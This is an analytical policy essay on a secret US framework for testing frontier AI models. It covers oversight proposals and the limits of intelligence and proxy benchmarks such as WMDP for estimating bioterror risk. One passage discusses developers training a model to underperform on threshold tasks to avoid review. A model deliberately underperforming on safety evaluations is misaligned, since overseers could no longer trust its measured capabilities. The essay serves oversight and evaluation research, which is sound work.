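The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day Forlini (2026) reported from a meeting of technology companies in Washington that the White House had no plans to release the framework. Fortune (2026) added that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or which firms were trusted partners.

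Some of the framework's contents became public anyway. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". "National security risks" is broader than the cyber capabilities in the order, so officials might be able to add biological risk to the framework without a new order. Leaving out open models would be a serious gap in a biological version, because a developer can't add safeguards to weights that other people have already downloaded. A day after the Axios report, The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

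CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies must publish the results of a government review, or even reveal that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but readers learned nothing about what the government found. Outsiders also had to trust Anthropic's report the following week that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

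The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This is a narrower demand than asking for test results, and it is harder to rebut because an attacker gains nothing from reading a legal opinion.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed FOIA requests on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it supports rigorous testing of frontier models. It objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get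 them first, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

This overstates what the order does, since it rules out compulsory approval. But after the June dispute, a company that has watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which cover 30 records and 60 pages. The table compares the grounds for withholding with how much the material would probably help an attacker.

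| Material | Official ground for secrecy | Likely help to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmark tasks | Classified under the executive order | High, because they show what the government considers dangerous and how it tests for it |
| The threshold | Reportedly classified | Some, depending on how specific it is |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 7 pages | National security, the cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation | Low, unless it describes the tests |
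| Emails and a letter about trusted partners, 46 pages | National security, the same law, confidential business information | Some, because thieves would learn which firms hold unreleased models |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority, 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice | Very low |

The national security exemption applies to properly classified information, but Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or parts of it may have been classified all along. The rules allow officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs it. The letter also claimed that officials could not release any part of any record separately, which is surprising for a seven-page description of a voluntary programme. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling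 on any of this.

One of the other grounds for withholding information would not carry over well to biology. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects what companies tell the government about digital threats and was due to expire in December 2026 according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A company's report that someone had asked its model about a toxin would not obviously qualify for that protection. Officials would need another reason to withhold it, which may be why OpenAI asked for a separate exemption for data it gives to CAISI.

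### CAISI becomes CAISSI

On 29 September President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. The new name did not affect the unit's independence, but other changes may have. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to the report that CNA relayed. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to manage the unit with him.

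Critics of the staff's informal reporting to the White House worried that somebody might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the unit influence and money, which it badly lacks. Nobody in the story claims that an official has changed a finding. The critics worry that if one did, no outsider could tell, because there are no longer published reports to compare with what companies say.

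Cairncross's roles show how few people are involved. The NSA director must consult him before designating a model, his office handled the refusal to release the framework, and he reportedly helps manage the civilian unit that might otherwise provide a second opinion.

The administration has promised some further scrutiny. In October it created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At its first meeting, the task force decided to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to cover biosafety, cybersecurity and control over models, according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*. According to the Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, the task force has 120 days to produce a risk report. If that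 is the same report and the period began in early October, it is due around the start of February 2027. David Sacks, who warned in June that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, is a member of the council, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Mexican broadcaster N+.

The task force also met on 3 December with the companies that had signed September's voluntary safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement, including a promise of controls to monitor models in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity".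 However, the stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which does not cover a model that helps a user with a pathogen on request.

### What secrecy about thresholds protects

Officials have given only brief reasons for keeping the framework secret. According to The Daily Signal, the framework's defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing. In the October letter, officials wrote that disclosure could reasonably cause "grave damage to national security". They did not publicly explain how, but an argument for secrecy isn't hard to make, and it is stronger for the thresholds than for the rest of the framework.

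Publishing a threshold may reveal secret information that was used to choose it. Suppose an intelligence file shows that three groups gave up on a biological weapon at the same step. The government might then designate for early review any model that reliably helps with that step. From the published threshold, a fourth group would learn which step to worry about, and the first three might learn that someone had been watching them. Attackers would also be able to see which models fall just below the threshold and have therefore escaped early review.

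The other argument for secrecy is that developers would game a published threshold. A company that wanted to avoid a 30-day delay could train its model to do badly on the relevant tasks. But it would need to know the tasks, or at least estimate the model's score, so publishing "60% of tasks" without the tasks would be little help. The order also directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy therefore keeps the threshold from people with no motive to game it, while developers, who have the strongest motive, are among the most likely to learn it. Gaming would be a much better reason for secrecy if the reviews were compulsory, but they are voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid one can decline.

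A sensible compromise would be for governments to describe their thresholds in ordinary language and keep the tasks and cut-off scores secret. AI developers already do this for biology. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes helping people with a basic technical background from helping experts pursue a novel weapon, and an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing that distinction. An equally general government threshold would at least let outsiders debate whether it was set at the right level. However, even a general description might reveal too much if the threshold rests on a particular secret, such as the step at which the three groups failed.

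### A second assessor inside the fence

Someone still has to check the parts that stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is a little ambiguous on this point, since it assigns several agencies to develop the benchmarks, but the NSA is one of them and its director has the final say. The director is therefore the person best placed to find a mistake in the benchmark, despite having approved it.

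The group's main proposal is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These private organisations, such as MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work mostly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services. Under that programme, outside assessors examine a service before the government authorises it.

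A second assessor would catch some errors, though fewer than one might hope. If the NSA's tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and the second assessor also misses one in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if half of the NSA's misses come from a flaw in a benchmark that the second assessor also uses, both will miss about one in 19. The second assessor therefore has to be free to criticise the questions and write its own. It also needs complete transcripts. According to N+, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only the final result can miss a serious error made along the way.

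Centres that are independent of developers could still depend on the government. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to designate the centres, and a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating sensitive information about models in federal systems makes those systems a target, and each additional assessor would be another place to steal it from.

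The named centres also qualify because of their work on AI and cybersecurity. A biological version would need people who have grown pathogens as well as people who understand language models. Some of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded centres and have such staff, but they are also the obvious candidates to run the classified biological tests. One laboratory could check another's work, as long as no laboratory did both jobs for the same model.

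### Separating the rule from the ruling

Having one body write the standard and another apply it costs less than adding a new assessor, and it would keep an agency under pressure to approve a model from quietly moving the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a similar arrangement for trusted partners, in which NIST would consult the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what a partner does. A hospital or water company could check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal.

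For biological testing, a civilian body advised by outside scientists could publish a method that specifies what counts as uplift, what baseline to use and how many trials are enough. A security agency would then choose the secret tasks and run them. That would keep the sensitive part with people who have clearances and open the rest to criticism. CAISSI would be the natural body to write the method, but not while it reports to the same White House officials who have a say in the ruling, because the separation would then be only formal.

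### Auditors whom someone else pays

September's accord relies on external auditors, but they will monitor companies rather than the government's tests, and the companies will hire them. According to N+, such evaluators depend on developers who can limit their access and disregard their conclusions. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force, told CNBC in October that auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. This would be a real improvement on self-reporting if officials had enough staff to do the verification, but CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year suggests they may not.

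A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan goes further. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that it would give CAISI $100 million a year and have the unit license "independent verification organizations". Each frontier developer would have to retain one to judge whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own rules. The draft apparently didn't compel companies to act on the findings, though an aide to Trahan said the final version would. The bill would also stop states from passing their own laws on AI development for three years, a provision many supporters of AI safety disliked.

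Licensing makes it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent firm, but the developer can still choose the licensed firm that asks the fewest questions. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would address this problem more directly, because one independent body would handle both accreditation and funding.

None of these plans clearly gives auditors access to the government's classified benchmarks, and for biology that access would be worth adding. An auditor with a security clearance who had seen both a company's test and the government's could say whether they agreed, without describing either. Reporting that "the company's test missed two problems that the classified test found" would inform the public and disclose no biology. The auditor would need protection against officials who wanted to classify such statements.

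### What Congress can do

Members of Congress can ask to see classified material that no court would give to a campaign group, and in August some of them started asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News. They will soon have more reason to persist, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a long list of promised investigations that includes AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. At the start of December, it was still unsettled whether a special panel on AI would do the work, since some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

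Congressional oversight has a democratic legitimacy that a research centre lacks, but it is poorly suited to finding technical mistakes, because few members or staff could tell a good uplift study from a bad one. They could send the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which has staff with clearances and experience of examining secret programmes. Partisanship is another difficulty. The opposition has an incentive to find a classified assessment alarming and the governing party has an incentive to find it fine, and the public will hear both views without being able to read the assessment.

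Congress could help most by setting rules that apply even when nobody is investigating. It could require the testing unit to publish a short unclassified statement for every model it assesses, giving the fields tested, the number of tasks, who wrote them, and whether any assessor disagreed with the result. It could also give the unit's director a fixed term, so that nobody could remove a director after four days, as the White House removed Collin Burns in April. Officials could still redact sensitive details under their own rules, but they would have to break a law to stop the reports again, rather than just give an instruction.

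## How much secret intelligence improves estimates of who might attack

Even if the US government published every test it has run on an AI model, readers would still not know how many people might use the model for an attack. Hersman and Nelson think AI companies need classified intelligence to estimate that number. Outsiders can't read current intelligence to check whether it would help, but enough older assessments have become public to give some idea of how accurate secret intelligence on biological weapons is, and where it is wrong.

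### What a doubled success rate means

Suppose a careful test finds that an AI system doubles the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that nobody knows the yearly number of attempts (N × p in the formula for expected attacks) to within a factor of 100. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Attempts per year | Attacks per year without AI | Attacks per year with AI | One added attack every |
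| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 5,000 years |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 500 years |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50 years |

In every row, the test result is the same and the system doubles the risk. But a government might reasonably ignore one added attack in 5,000 years and spend a great deal to prevent one in 50 years.

Better testing would not narrow this range. If a less precise test showed only that the system multiplies the chance of success by between 1.5 and 3, the highest estimate of added attacks would be 400 times the lowest. A perfect test would reduce that ratio to 100, while knowing the exact number of attempts would reduce it to 4.

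Some decisions don't depend on the number of attempts. If one model doubles a novice's chance of success and another triples it, the second is more dangerous however many novices try. A developer can compare two safeguards in the same way. The number matters for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or whether to worry more about individuals or organised groups.

### Attempts that never made the news

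The factor of 100 is realistic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people, would cause an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. Its model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the shares who could make a virus in a laboratory, could also manage it in the real world, and would try in a given year. It then accounts for the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the likely deaths.

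He estimated that 89,000 people could currently do the work, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, a factor of about 18. He estimated that 0.3 per million trained biologists would try each year, with a range from 0.03 to 3, a factor of 100. He is therefore much less certain about intentions than about ability, even though experts disagree strongly about ability too.

Righetti's methods for estimating intentions gave very different answers. He estimated about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year from past cases, and about 0.1 from a comparison with other rare violence, such as plots to kill American presidents. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100, though Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question.

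He expects this number to be harder to estimate than the others, but thinks government agencies with private information may have more ways to estimate it. His example is ricin, a plant poison. About eight incidents in the United States have become public this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times as many. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many people who intend to use a poison never get as far as an incident. Ricin is also a poor guide to epidemics because it doesn't spread from person to person. But a gap that large suggests that public lists miss a lot.

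Some of the missing cases are unclassified. Righetti points out that local and state police have no general duty to report foiled extremist plots to the federal government. Some of the evidence is probably in police files that nobody has collected and that declassification wouldn't release.

The value of secret files for estimating how often people attempt biological attacks depends almost entirely on how many unpublished cases the files contain. Suppose the public record contains two serious attempts in 30 years. If attempts occur at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.24 attempts a year, so its upper end is about 30 times its lower end. Two more cases from secret files would reduce that ratio to about 9, and 20 more would reduce it to about 2.4. An agency could therefore give outsiders most of the benefit by publishing a single total for the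 whole period, without names, places or methods.

The calculation assumes a steady rate of attacks, but the rate of terrorism changes over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Even an exact count of past attempts could therefore be a poor predictor of future ones.

### Secret assessments that went wrong

Intelligence agencies have more experience assessing states than lone attackers, but they have still made large mistakes about states. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. Righetti cites an estimate that the Soviet programme cost $35 billion, compared with $700 million for the American one. Western agencies suspected cheating but badly underestimated its scale until 1989,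 when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, confirmed and added to Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992.

Outsiders did worse than American intelligence analysts on at least one part of the Soviet case. After anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the analysts suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that explanation plausible through much of the 1980s. After Russia allowed an investigation in the city, a team led by Meselson showed in a 1994 paper that the analysts were right.

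Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented this claim to the United Nations. Investigators found no such laboratories after the war. In 2005 the Robb-Silberman Commission, appointed by President Bush to examine the failure, reported that the claim rested almost entirely on one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. American officers had almost no direct contact with him. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated his reports without establishing whether he was truthful, and doubts about him inside the CIA didn't reach the policymakers who relied on him.

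The same commission found the opposite error in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's biological work was small but further along than American agencies had believed before they captured its papers and laboratories.

Because the agencies have both overestimated and underestimated threats, outsiders can't correct for secrecy by assuming that the real threat is always worse or milder than officials say. The Iraqi case also shows a risk of sharing intelligence. If a threat fusion centre had existed in 2002, it might have passed the claim about mobile laboratories to companies in a short, unclassified warning with the source removed. The companies could not have found out that the claim had only one source, and they might have tested their products against a programme that didn't exist.

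### A risk model that reviewers told the government not to use

Access to secrets doesn't guarantee a sound method either. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that multiplied probabilities along a chain of events, from the terrorists' choice of a pathogen to the number of deaths. The National Research Council reviewed it in 2008 and advised against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected the faults in the assessment.

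The reviewers objected mainly that the model treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities. That works for a valve in a chemical plant, but a terrorist who learns that the government has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease can pick another. The reviewers also found the model needlessly complicated and too poorly documented for others to check. Righetti, who takes account of this debate, kept his own model to six parameters so that readers could change them. The formula for expected attacks is simpler still, but it also ignores terrorists' ability to adapt if anyone treats p as a constant.

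Some critics think that intelligence agencies study the wrong things. *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that many American assessments overemphasise narrow technical detail and neglect the social and scientific conditions that affect whether terrorists can use the science. It adds that analysts have only limited, ad hoc contact with scientific advisers. An article carried by PRI (2016), a public radio network, similarly complains that during the dispute over the two bird flu papers, the government's biosecurity advisers concentrated on technical questions and consulted the intelligence agencies only after issuing their first recommendations. The article recommends involving both the agencies and social scientists who study what terrorists want.

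The plans for the government's biodefence laboratory fit this criticism. According to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), a 2004 presentation described the threat assessments that officials planned for the laboratory. The work was about pathogens and how someone might turn them into weapons, and officials originally meant to classify all of it. Research like this can help to estimate s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many people would make an attempt. The classified record may well contain more about what an attacker could build than about who would want to build it.

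### What open research found out about Aum Shinrikyo

The most detailed public account of a terrorist group's biological programme came largely from interviews with imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues conducted the interviews. CNAS published their study in 2011 and a second edition in 2012.

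Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts fewer than two dozen technical members. The cult's attempts with botulinum toxin and anthrax all failed, but it made the nerve agent sarin. Danzig and his colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier for such a group than biological ones. Drawing on the second edition of their report, Righetti writes that the botulinum work likely failed because of poor laboratory practice rather than ignorance of some secret fact.

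Evaluators of AI systems could read this information about Aum Shinrikyo without a clearance, and they would like to have the same information about other groups. A model that corrects poor laboratory practice might have helped Aum Shinrikyo, while one that recites facts about botulism probably wouldn't have.

But complete information about a case doesn't settle how to interpret it. CSIS emphasises that the cult carried out many of the necessary steps with a tiny fraction of the 4,500 people who worked in the American programme during the Second World War, and presents this as evidence that the barriers have been falling. Someone more sceptical could accept the same facts and argue that the barriers were still high, because the cult failed repeatedly despite its wealth.

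Open research also had unusual advantages in this case, because the police had arrested the leaders, trials had made much of the evidence public, and some prisoners were willing to talk. Even so, the study appeared 16 years after the attack. Classified files would not have provided the information any sooner, since American agencies had hardly noticed the cult before 1995.

### Asking experts instead

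Where cases are scarce, governments and researchers ask experts for estimates. In a 2005 survey organised by Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti mentions, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at about 50%. In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the commission arguably failed to substantiate this prediction in its report.

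There was no mass-casualty biological attack in either period. Insurgents in Iraq did put chlorine in bombs, so whether the forecasts failed depends on what counts as the kind of attack they predicted, and one period without an attack wouldn't refute a 50% forecast. The congressional commission's forecast was no more precise than that of Lugar's experts, although the commission could presumably get classified briefings that most of them could not. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticises the wider habit of presenting bioterrorism as imminent without much analysis of who the terrorists are.

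*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), a more careful study published in *Science*, reported what American experts thought. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015) presented the results to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. The study used a modified Delphi method, with 59 participants and two rounds. In this method, people answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again, which lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior.

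The experts disagreed widely about how likely a large attack was within ten years, but they rated the use of biological weapons by states as significantly less likely than use by terrorists and other non-state actors. They thought religious extremists were the most likely attackers, but not significantly more likely than other non-state groups. They also disagreed about how likely intelligence agencies were to give a usable warning of an attack, and the chart of their answers runs from 5% to 75%.

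Boddie's presentation doesn't compare the participants who had read classified assessments with those who hadn't, which would be the direct way to find out whether secrets change such judgements. The group did include specialists in defence, counterterrorism and national security. Some of them had presumably seen classified material, so access to secrets evidently hadn't produced a consensus in the field.

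In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

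In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but a model had already done it by April 2025. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

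The institute recruited from leading biology laboratories, biosecurity workshops and think tanks, and 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They are well placed to judge how AI might change an attacker's chance of success, but it is less clear that they can estimate how many attackers there are. The 0.3% baseline depends on both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Righetti's results are similar but don't independently confirm the survey's. His estimate for lone attackers rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI gives substantial help with laboratory work and planning. However, he used the institute's survey as one of his sources, and the 11 people who checked his estimates could see his analysis.

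The Forecasting Research Institute later had people forecast the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices before it was known. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After the participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, and the estimates moved much closer together. People also tend to converge when they see what others think, so the narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. But an experiment with harmless materials apparently reduced the disagreement without any secret intelligence.

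The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an epidemic would only double. They evidently thought that much of the risk came from people whose success such a trial doesn't measure, so the estimate again depends on who the attackers are.

### The lone novice in AI threat models

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, agrees with Hersman and Nelson that developers focus too much on a lone attacker with a virus, and adds radiological devices to the neglected threats. He says companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but don't usually report whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. The companies seem to have noticed this gap, since Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives with at least five years' experience, and OpenAI reportedly sought someone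 similar for biological and chemical risks.

Missing intelligence explains only part of this pattern. Righetti also chose lone attackers and epidemics, and he gives two other reasons. Epidemics could kill far more people than most other attacks, and lone individuals are currently among the least likely to succeed, so AI could make the most difference to them. He warns that the result is more like a lower bound on the total biological risk, and that state programmes and anthrax need their own analysis. Novices are also easier to study, because a laboratory can recruit a hundred of them but not a hundred state weapons scientists.

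Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for the neglect of chemical weapons, because Danzig and his colleagues reported publicly in 2011 that Aum Shinrikyo found them easier than biological ones. Hersman and Nelson also see reason to watch for chemical plots because a person who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one. That is plausible, though they give no example.

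Public sources can add a good deal of detail to descriptions of attackers. Righetti's taxonomy has five types of actor. The weakest is one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. The strongest is a world-class team with up to $10 billion, probably connected to a state. He illustrates the levels in between with published estimates of what real programmes spent, including Aum Shinrikyo's, South Africa's ($30 million) and Iraq's ($80 million).

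Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious attempt in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They argue that most tests ignore differences between attackers. A small extremist cell would ask a chatbot basic questions about getting hold of any agent, while a state would start with much more knowledge and ask about novel agents or industrial-scale production. An answer that greatly helps the cell could therefore be useless to the state.

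Ten experts first broke a bacterial attack down into 117 tasks, including non-technical ones such as avoiding the police. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask while doing each task. The team removed duplicates, general questions about terrorism, and anything that was easy to answer without AI, which reduced the set from 2,991 questions to 1,361. They published the general structure but restricted the full task list to vetted users, because the list might serve as a plan.

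Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who develops such tests has ever planned a biological attack, so the tests have to rely on past cases and deduction. Graduate students can stand in fairly well for unskilled attackers, but the project had no comparable stand-ins for a state's weapons scientists. The project also covers only bacteria so far, which leaves out the viruses that dominate developers' threat models.

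Some secret knowledge may have reached the project indirectly. The experts' current and former employers included the National Intelligence Council and the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction. People who have spent years reading classified files still remember them after changing jobs, and they can say that a task matters without disclosing why. This is an easy way to get some benefit from the files, but readers can't tell which judgements rest on evidence and which are only opinion.

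### Which questions the files could answer

Intelligence files probably contain the least about lone attackers, who feature most in AI threat models. Righetti cites American research which found that lone terrorists remained free for an average of 1,900 days after their first act of preparation, compared with 370 days for groups. Some of the individuals may have done very little in that time, so the average may exaggerate how well they hid. Still, members of a group have to talk to each other, and they can be overheard or betray one another. Access to the files would therefore mainly improve estimates for groups and states.

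| Question about attackers | Could secret records answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| How many plots have the authorities detected? | Mostly, if someone also collected the local police files |
| Where did known groups fail? | Often, from informants and captured papers; open researchers can sometimes find out after a trial |
| What are state programmes working on? | Partly, but the answer may depend on a few sources, who may be wrong or lying |
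| How many people are interested but have drawn no attention? | No |
| How many more would try if they expected AI to help? | No |

No one, including intelligence agencies, can know how many people will attempt a biological attack once AI can help them, because that depends on decisions people haven't made yet. If the prospect of help from AI makes people more likely to try, the past rate of attempts no longer applies, however accurately an agency has recorded it. Righetti's model assumes that substantial help from AI would double the rate among people without a biology doctorate, but this is his own judgement, and classified files from before such systems existed couldn't confirm it.

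Agencies might be able to detect an increase in attempts once it had begun. If they discover a constant share of attempts, and the number they discover rises from two a year to six, attempts have probably tripled, even if nobody knows what the share is. A regular public statement about the trend would help AI developers more than a one-off briefing about old cases. It would be misleading, however, if AI also made attackers harder to catch, because the number of detected plots could then stay level while attempts rose. Hersman and Nelson warn that AI can help people hide their tracks.

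## Whether tests built without restricted information measure dangerous capability

Developers and outside evaluators use tests to estimate how much an AI system helps attackers, which even perfect intelligence about the attackers would not reveal. Civilian scientists write most of these tests without access to classified files. They can't lawfully test actual weapons work, so they use harmless proxy tasks. They also have to guess which skills matter most, because evidence about the technical obstacles malicious actors face is confidential, as the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted.

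### From a harmless task to a real attempt

An evaluator who draws a conclusion about attacks from a proxy task makes at least two inferences. The first is that whoever does well on the proxy would also do well on the dangerous task it stands for, for example that a person who can grow harmless cells could also grow a pathogen. The second is that a person who can do the dangerous task could carry out a whole attack, which also involves obtaining materials, avoiding the police and getting many steps to work in sequence. An evaluator who tested a model by itself also infers that an ordinary user could get the same performance out of it. CSET warned NIST that people easily overinterpret success at one task as a sign of broader ability.

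Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting through each, which gives about a 3.1% chance of completing all five. A model that guarantees success at one stage doubles the overall chance to 6.3%. A model that raises the chance at every stage to 60% increases the overall chance more, to 7.8%, but a small study of any single stage would probably miss the improvement. If there is also a sixth stage that only one attacker in 100 gets through, and neither model helps with it, all these totals fall by a factor of 100. The first model still doubles the risk, but only from about 0.03% to 0.06%.

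A proxy overstates the danger when it removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. A laboratory study may supply the equipment and ingredients, and a written test may phrase the question in technical terms that a novice wouldn't know to use. One part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, requires models to find errors planted in published protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

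A proxy test understates the danger if it leaves out the steps where a model would help most, if its participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker would, or if the evaluator fails to get the model to do its best. The same study can also contain errors that overstate the danger, so it is often unclear whether the result is too high or too low.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators specify who the attacker is, what help they already have, and which bottleneck the model removes or eases. This is good advice, but the bottleneck that stopped a state programme may be secret.

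### WMDP and its 122 withheld questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was an early attempt to build a public test from knowledge that is close to dangerous but not dangerous itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop and were meant to cover knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. For example, published research on altering existing viruses is a precursor to developing a new one.

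The team filtered the questions in three steps. Experts flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with two sets of export controls, the ITAR and the EAR.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from their public test as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. They gave both tests to two fairly small models, which scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. They then used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. Scores on the public biology questions fell from 66% and 76% to around 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and scores on the private questions fell to a similar level.

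This is unusually direct evidence that a filtered test can substitute for a more sensitive one, but the private questions were only slightly more sensitive. Academics and consultants wrote them for the same project and in the same format as the public ones. The experiment does not show that the public questions could substitute for questions based on a weapons programme's files. With only 122 questions, each private score has a margin of error of plus or minus about eight percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

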